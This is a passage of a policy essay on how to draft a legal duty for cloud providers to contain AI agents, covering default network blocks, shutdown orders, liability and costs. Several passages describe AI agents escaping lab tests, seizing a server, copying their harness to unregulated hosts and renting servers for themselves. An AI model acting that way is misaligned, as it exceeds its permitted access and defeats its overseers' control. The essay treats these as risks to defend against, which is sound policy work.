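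When a cloud provider is also the developer, it may be responsible for checking itself. Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked providers and developers have strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers, and say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use of computers internal. Van der Hout likewise advises customers to seek independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent service and the security controls.

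This applies especially to tests inside laboratories, where the developer is also the deployer. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop ExploitGym after an alert. Companies in this position should let outsiders test their boundaries and run shutdown drills, and the staff who can stop an agent should not report to the managers who need the test finished.

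## How to write a containment duty for cloud providers

Anyone drafting a containment duty has to decide which providers and workloads it covers, what providers must achieve, and whether customers can opt out. They also have to decide what providers must know about their customers, who can order a shutdown, what providers must report, and what legal protection providers get for complying.

### Which providers and workloads to cover

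A rule can define its scope by computing power, company size or type of service. The US Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), chose computing power for a rule on rented chips in November 2026. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the receiving data centre will give a company from China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or roughly 94 servers with eight chips each. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings.

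A chip count suits a rule about training large models, but it would miss most agents, because a coding agent's microVM needs no AI chips.

A threshold based on company size is easy to check and spares small firms. But exempt providers would be an obvious place for an agent to put a copy of its harness, which needs only one small server.

If a duty covers only services sold for running agents, providers know which products it applies to and can change the settings without disturbing anyone's website. But customers can also run agents on ordinary virtual machines, which the duty would not cover. A drafter can address this by putting strict duties on agent services and requiring providers to have a basic ability to cut off every machine they rent out.

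### Equipment or result

If a rule requires specific equipment, an inspector only has to check that the equipment is installed. But such a rule could give one supplier a monopoly. HotHardware reported in September that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, so a rule requiring that kind of monitoring might have forced AWS to install NVIDIA's cards alongside its own.

A rule can instead require a result, for example that network limits hold even when the agent has administrator rights on its machine. A provider could achieve this with a Nitro card, a BlueField card or a filter on a separate server, and an acceptance test could check it. The AI Kill Switch Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, similarly lists actions a company must be able to take without naming equipment. A small provider may not know which designs satisfy the rule, so the regulator should publish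 a few acceptable ones without forbidding others.

### Offered, on by default or compulsory

A duty only to offer containment would change little at AWS, which already offers Nitro Sandboxes at no extra charge. It also would not have helped in Irregular's test environment, where both companies believed the machines had no internet connection.

A default block keeps connections closed when nobody has considered whether to open them. The customer can still open them, but somebody has to do so deliberately, and the provider can record who it was.

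A compulsory block would also protect outsiders from customers who make bad choices. But it would stop research agents from reading websites that nobody can list in advance. The block makes more sense for tests in which a developer has switched off a model's protections against misuse, since nearly all the well-documented break-ins of 2026 happened during laboratory tests. The provider cannot recognise such a test, so the customer would have to declare it.

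### What the provider must know about customers

Under the new export rule, suppliers have to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge also includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding the facts. An earlier rule in the Federal Register made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China.

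A containment rule could borrow the presumption. The provider would ask who the customer is, who can answer an emergency call, and whether the agent is taking part in a test without its usual protections. If the customer did not answer, the provider would treat the agent as high-risk and keep the block on. The provider would not have to investigate what it has no means of finding out. A customer could still lie, but the lie would count against the customer in any later lawsuit. The export rule's ownership checks would add little here, because the provider would learn almost nothing about what an agent is doing from knowing who owns the company.

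### Who can order a shutdown

Under the Kill Switch Act, an agency gives the order and the company can object afterwards. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require a judge's approval first. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale.

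Asking a judge beforehand guards against abuse, but it takes time. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of a server about four hours after the alert, and officials would have needed much of that time just to gather evidence.

Both proposals are about whole models, which may have millions of users. Cutting off one customer's machines does far less damage, so a law can allow it on weaker evidence. An agency could issue a short-term order that lapses unless a judge extends it.

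A cloud rule should let the customer, as well as the provider, object to an order. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives the order can ask for reconsideration or go to court, and a cloud provider has little reason to pay lawyers to defend one customer's agent. The bill would also keep an order in force if the agency does not answer an objection, but under a cloud rule, an unanswered order against a single customer should expire.

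### Reports and protection from liability

The victim of an attack needs a short warning at once, while a regulator can wait a few days for a fuller account of which control failed. A law that requires reports may take years to produce any. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but its final rule had been postponed to May 2026. A separate law that protects companies from liability for sharing threat information lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only to September 2026. A containment law should therefore include its own liability protection for reports.

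The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' reports from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption is sensible for unrepaired flaws, but the regulator should still publish totals. Reports should also cover tests that reach outside systems, which the bill leaves out.

A second bill shows why providers might want protection from lawsuits. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A company that only rents out the machine does not clearly fit either description, but one that also sells its own agents probably does. A containment standard would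 help courts decide what "reasonable safeguards" means.

Full immunity for providers that comply would go too far. A provider could pass its annual test, ignore a warning the next day and owe nothing to a company that its customer's agent attacked. Under a weaker protection, courts would presume that a compliant provider took reasonable care, but victims could prove otherwise.

A provider also needs protection from liability to its customers if it cuts off an agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Many contracts already offer similar protection. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which exclude liability for any loss the customer suffers because of a suspension.

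### A sample clause

The following clause combines these choices. Its time limits are placeholders that a regulator would have to set from real drills.

1. If a provider sells a service for running AI agents or code written by AI models, each session starts with all outside connections blocked except those the customer has listed. The block must hold even if the agent has administrator rights on its own machine.
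2. The customer may lift the block, but not with any credential the agent can obtain. The provider records who lifted it. The block returns after 90 days unless the customer lifts it again.
3. The customer may not lift the block for a test in which it has switched off a model's protections against misuse. It may still list individual destinations.
4. For every machine it rents out, the provider must be able to cut all network connections within 15 minutes of deciding to do so, including connections to models it hosts. It must be able to do this without turning the machine off.
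5. The provider verifies each customer's identity and keeps contact details for a person who can respond at any hour.
6. The regulator may order a provider to cut off a named customer's machines for up to 72 hours if evidence shows that an agent on them is causing serious harm to others or is about to. Only a judge may extend the order. The provider and the customer may both challenge it.
7. The provider warns affected outsiders as soon as it can identify them. It reports to the regulator within 72 hours if the block fails or if it cuts off an agent that has harmed outsiders, even during a test.
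8. If a provider has passed an independent test of these controls in the past year, courts presume that it took reasonable care. An injured person may prove otherwise.
9. Nothing in this rule requires a provider to read the content of customers' traffic.

### The clause in the three arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the clause binds | Where it does nothing | Where it would overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
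| One-cloud | The agent's sandbox starts blocked, and the provider must be able to cut its network and its calls to the model | Harm through a listed connection | Agents that need the open web have to renew their exemption every 90 days |
| Two-cloud | The provider of the agent's machine has the same duties | The model's host can keep answering a copy of the agent that runs elsewhere | The list may become useless paperwork if it includes a model host that also stores files |
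| Self-run | The provider must know the customer and be able to cut off the server | The default block does not apply to a bare server, and the agent can keep working inside it | A cut-off also disconnects the customer's other work on that server |

The coding agent from the earlier example would start with connections to its code host, package server and model. If it began attacking the code host, the provider could disconnect it within 15 minutes. The clause would not stop the agent from copying a database password into a public README, because the customer had listed the code host, so preventing that leak would remain the deployer's job.

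The 90-day renewal could easily become a formality. Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, and a customer with hundreds of research agents would probably renew all their exemptions with one click. A regulator could drop the renewal for agents that hold no valuable credentials and can only read pages.

The identity check is the broadest part of the clause because it would apply even to someone renting a small server for a blog, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Limiting the check to agent services and large servers would spare them, but an agent could then rent a small server for itself without being checked. A reasonable compromise might be to require only a working contact and a traceable payment for small servers.

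In the Hugging Face breach, the clause would have applied to the sandbox Modal sold to its customer, but not to the test environment OpenAI built for itself. The customer's sandbox would have started without open internet access, although the customer might have lifted the block. The ban on lifting the block during dangerous tests also covers only rented agent services. To cover a laboratory's own environment, a legislature would have to put a matching duty on developers.

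### An illustration of the cost per server

These figures use retail prices and some invented assumptions, so they show only the rough scale of the cost. Large providers pay less, and companies such as AWS already have suitable cards in their servers.

Technology Galaxy's *Nvidia BlueField-3 DPU with Hardware Encryption* lists a BlueField-3 card at $3,504.75. The product page *GPU-NVDPU-BA3220 NVIDIA B3220 DPU / SmartNIC* lists one card at €3,665.36, or €3,446 each for ten or more. Supermicro lists the original price of a version for storage systems as $2,578. BlueField-4, which Sentry needs, may well cost more.

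Exxact lists a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs at $335,087.50, and Anafrashop's *NVIDIA DGX B200 8x 180GB + full bussiness Std* lists NVIDIA's own version at $498,585.07. At the Technology Galaxy price, the card would add about 1 per cent to the price of the Exxact server and 0.7 per cent to that of NVIDIA's version. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B200 (8 GPUs)* lists this kind of machine for rent from $30,228 a month. Spread over three years, the card costs about $97 a month, or 0.3 per cent of that rent.

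Most agents run on ordinary servers, where the card adds proportionally more to the cost. If such a server costs $15,000 (an assumed price), the card adds 23 per cent. This comes to about 49 cents a month for each microVM if 200 share the server, or $9.74 if only ten do.

A 15-minute limit also requires someone on duty at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people, who would cost $750,000 a year at an assumed $150,000 each.

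| Servers | Card, per server per year | Staff, per server per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,168 | $7,500 | $8,668 |
| 1,000 | $1,168 | $750 | $1,918 |
| 100,000 | $1,168 | $7.50 | About $1,176 |

For the smallest provider, staff cost more than six times as much as cards. The table leaves out software, electricity, testing, and the time customers lose when the block stops legitimate work.

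### Five routes to a duty

Only a statute can do everything in the sample clause. It can bind providers that have no government contracts, create the power to order a shutdown and change who wins a lawsuit. It is also hard to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and that AI mattered to many voters. But some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. States may act first. On 18 November California published recommendations for AI safety legislation that include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

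A regulator can move faster if it already has the power it needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its export rule on rented chips into effect on publication, before the 60-day comment period ended. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also lobbied for a new statute, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company could use this history to challenge the rule in court. A containment rule based on export law would be even easier to challenge, since most agents involve no export of chips.

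The regulator also has to be able to do the work. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would issue shutdown orders through CISA, which the Atlantic Council describes as having no confirmed director and a reduced workforce. An earlier US bill proposed a dedicated AI Safety Review Office and included oversight of rented infrastructure. A new office could hire specialists, but it would take time to set up. A regulator may be most useful for setting the numbers, such as the 15-minute limit, under a statute that defines the powers.

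Government purchasing needs less new law, because agencies can write containment into their contracts, but private customers can still buy services without it. Purchasing rules can also be used for other aims. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, wants any kill switch law paired with a procurement policy that puts British-built technology first. His company would benefit from that policy, but favouring British technology would not itself improve containment, because an open network connection makes a British server no safer than an American one.

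Insurers could charge less to cover agents that run behind a tested block. So far, the cover that Mondaq describes is mostly for other losses. Some cyber policies pay for business interruption when IT systems fail, which may help a customer whose agent has been cut off but does not compensate the company the agent attacked. Insurers also have little data on how often deployed agents cause harm. A single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, which makes the risk hard to price.

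Contracts are the quickest route. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to consider adding the ability to intervene in AI systems to their vendor contracts before any law requires it. A bank can negotiate such terms, but a small business usually has to accept whatever the vendor offers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI company's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Unless compelled, vendors with strong bargaining power are more likely to pass the risk on than to accept a duty to contain it.

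### Customers who move elsewhere

A containment law should state plainly from the start whether it covers foreign data centres and resellers. Export controls show how customers respond when a rule covers one way of getting computing power but not another. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent them in neighbouring countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

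The export rule still applies once chips are abroad, so a foreign data centre needs permission to put chips it already has to a restricted use. Export licences could also require foreign data centres to maintain a tested cut-off. This would cover large installations of American chips but not an ordinary server in someone's office. If the agent on that server uses a hosted model, the model's host can still refuse its requests, but no duty on cloud providers will help if the agent uses an open-weight model on a private machine.

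Low costs would also give customers little reason to leave. Few companies would move their data to another country to save 49 cents a month per agent, though they might do so to keep their traffic from being inspected. That is another reason for the clause's last sentence.

### A minimum that nobody exceeds

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a mandate can produce a "lowest common denominator" standard, where companies meet the requirement and stop competing on safety. His objection was to Lieu's bill, but it also applies to cloud providers. A provider that can cut off an agent in 10 seconds has little reason to maintain that ability if the law allows 15 minutes.

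The article also compares AI with commercial drones, and blames years of approvals for holding back American companies while China took over the market. The comparison fits a rule that requires permission before launch better than a duty to maintain an emergency cut-off. Where connections are open by default today, even a modest minimum requirement would be an improvement.

The regulator can still give providers a reason to do better. It could publish each provider's drill times so customers can compare them, and tighten the limit every year to what three-quarters of providers already achieve. Courts could also drop the presumption of reasonable care if a provider knew of a cheap improvement and ignored it.

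### A switch that attracts attackers and politicians

Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because people feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure. Thierer considers any such power over communications technology extraordinarily dangerous if abused. The June export order led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone, which shows that an order's effects can go far beyond what its wording requires.

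One safeguard is to leave the switch with the company, as Lieu's bill would. The sample clause does the same and limits each order to a named customer and 72 hours. A legislature could also ban using orders in trade disputes and require the regulator to publish each order within a month.

Foreign customers may want more than that. ITPro cites a survey by Proton, a company that sells privacy services, in which 74 per cent of respondents worried about being cut off from services. A provider could reassure them by promising to challenge any order that lacks evidence of harm and to tell the customer immediately.

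Attackers could try to use the cut-off system to take a provider's customers offline. Providers should therefore require two employees with separate hardware keys to approve any large shutdown. They could also limit how many machines one command can disconnect, so that a stolen key causes a local failure instead of a national one.

### One supplier's product as the standard

A result-based rule can still favour one company if inspectors know only its product. Over 100 organisations have joined NVIDIA's platform, but HotHardware found AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta missing from the list and attributed this to their competition with NVIDIA in chips. OpenShell poses less of a problem than Sentry because it is open-source, and Help Net Security notes that others can extend it to platforms such as Arm's and Intel's.

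Depending on one supplier is also risky for reasons unrelated to its technology. Lau and colleagues report that NVIDIA's chief executive resigned on 12 November and that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. The board reinstated him 11 days later. None of this affected the network cards, but a country whose containment law depended on one company's products would have had reason to worry about support and updates. A regulator should make its test public and recommend no design until at least two independent ones have passed.

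### Small providers

Judging by the cost table, the staffing requirement would probably hurt small providers most. If 100 companies with 100 servers each shared one emergency team, the annual staff cost per server would fall from $7,500 to $75. The team would need authority to disconnect any member's machines, so the members would have to agree in advance on when it may do so.

The regulator could also give small providers more time to comply and let them run the filter on a separate ordinary server instead of buying a card for every machine. But it should not exempt them from the cut-off itself, because an agent would need only one exempt provider to host a copy of its harness.
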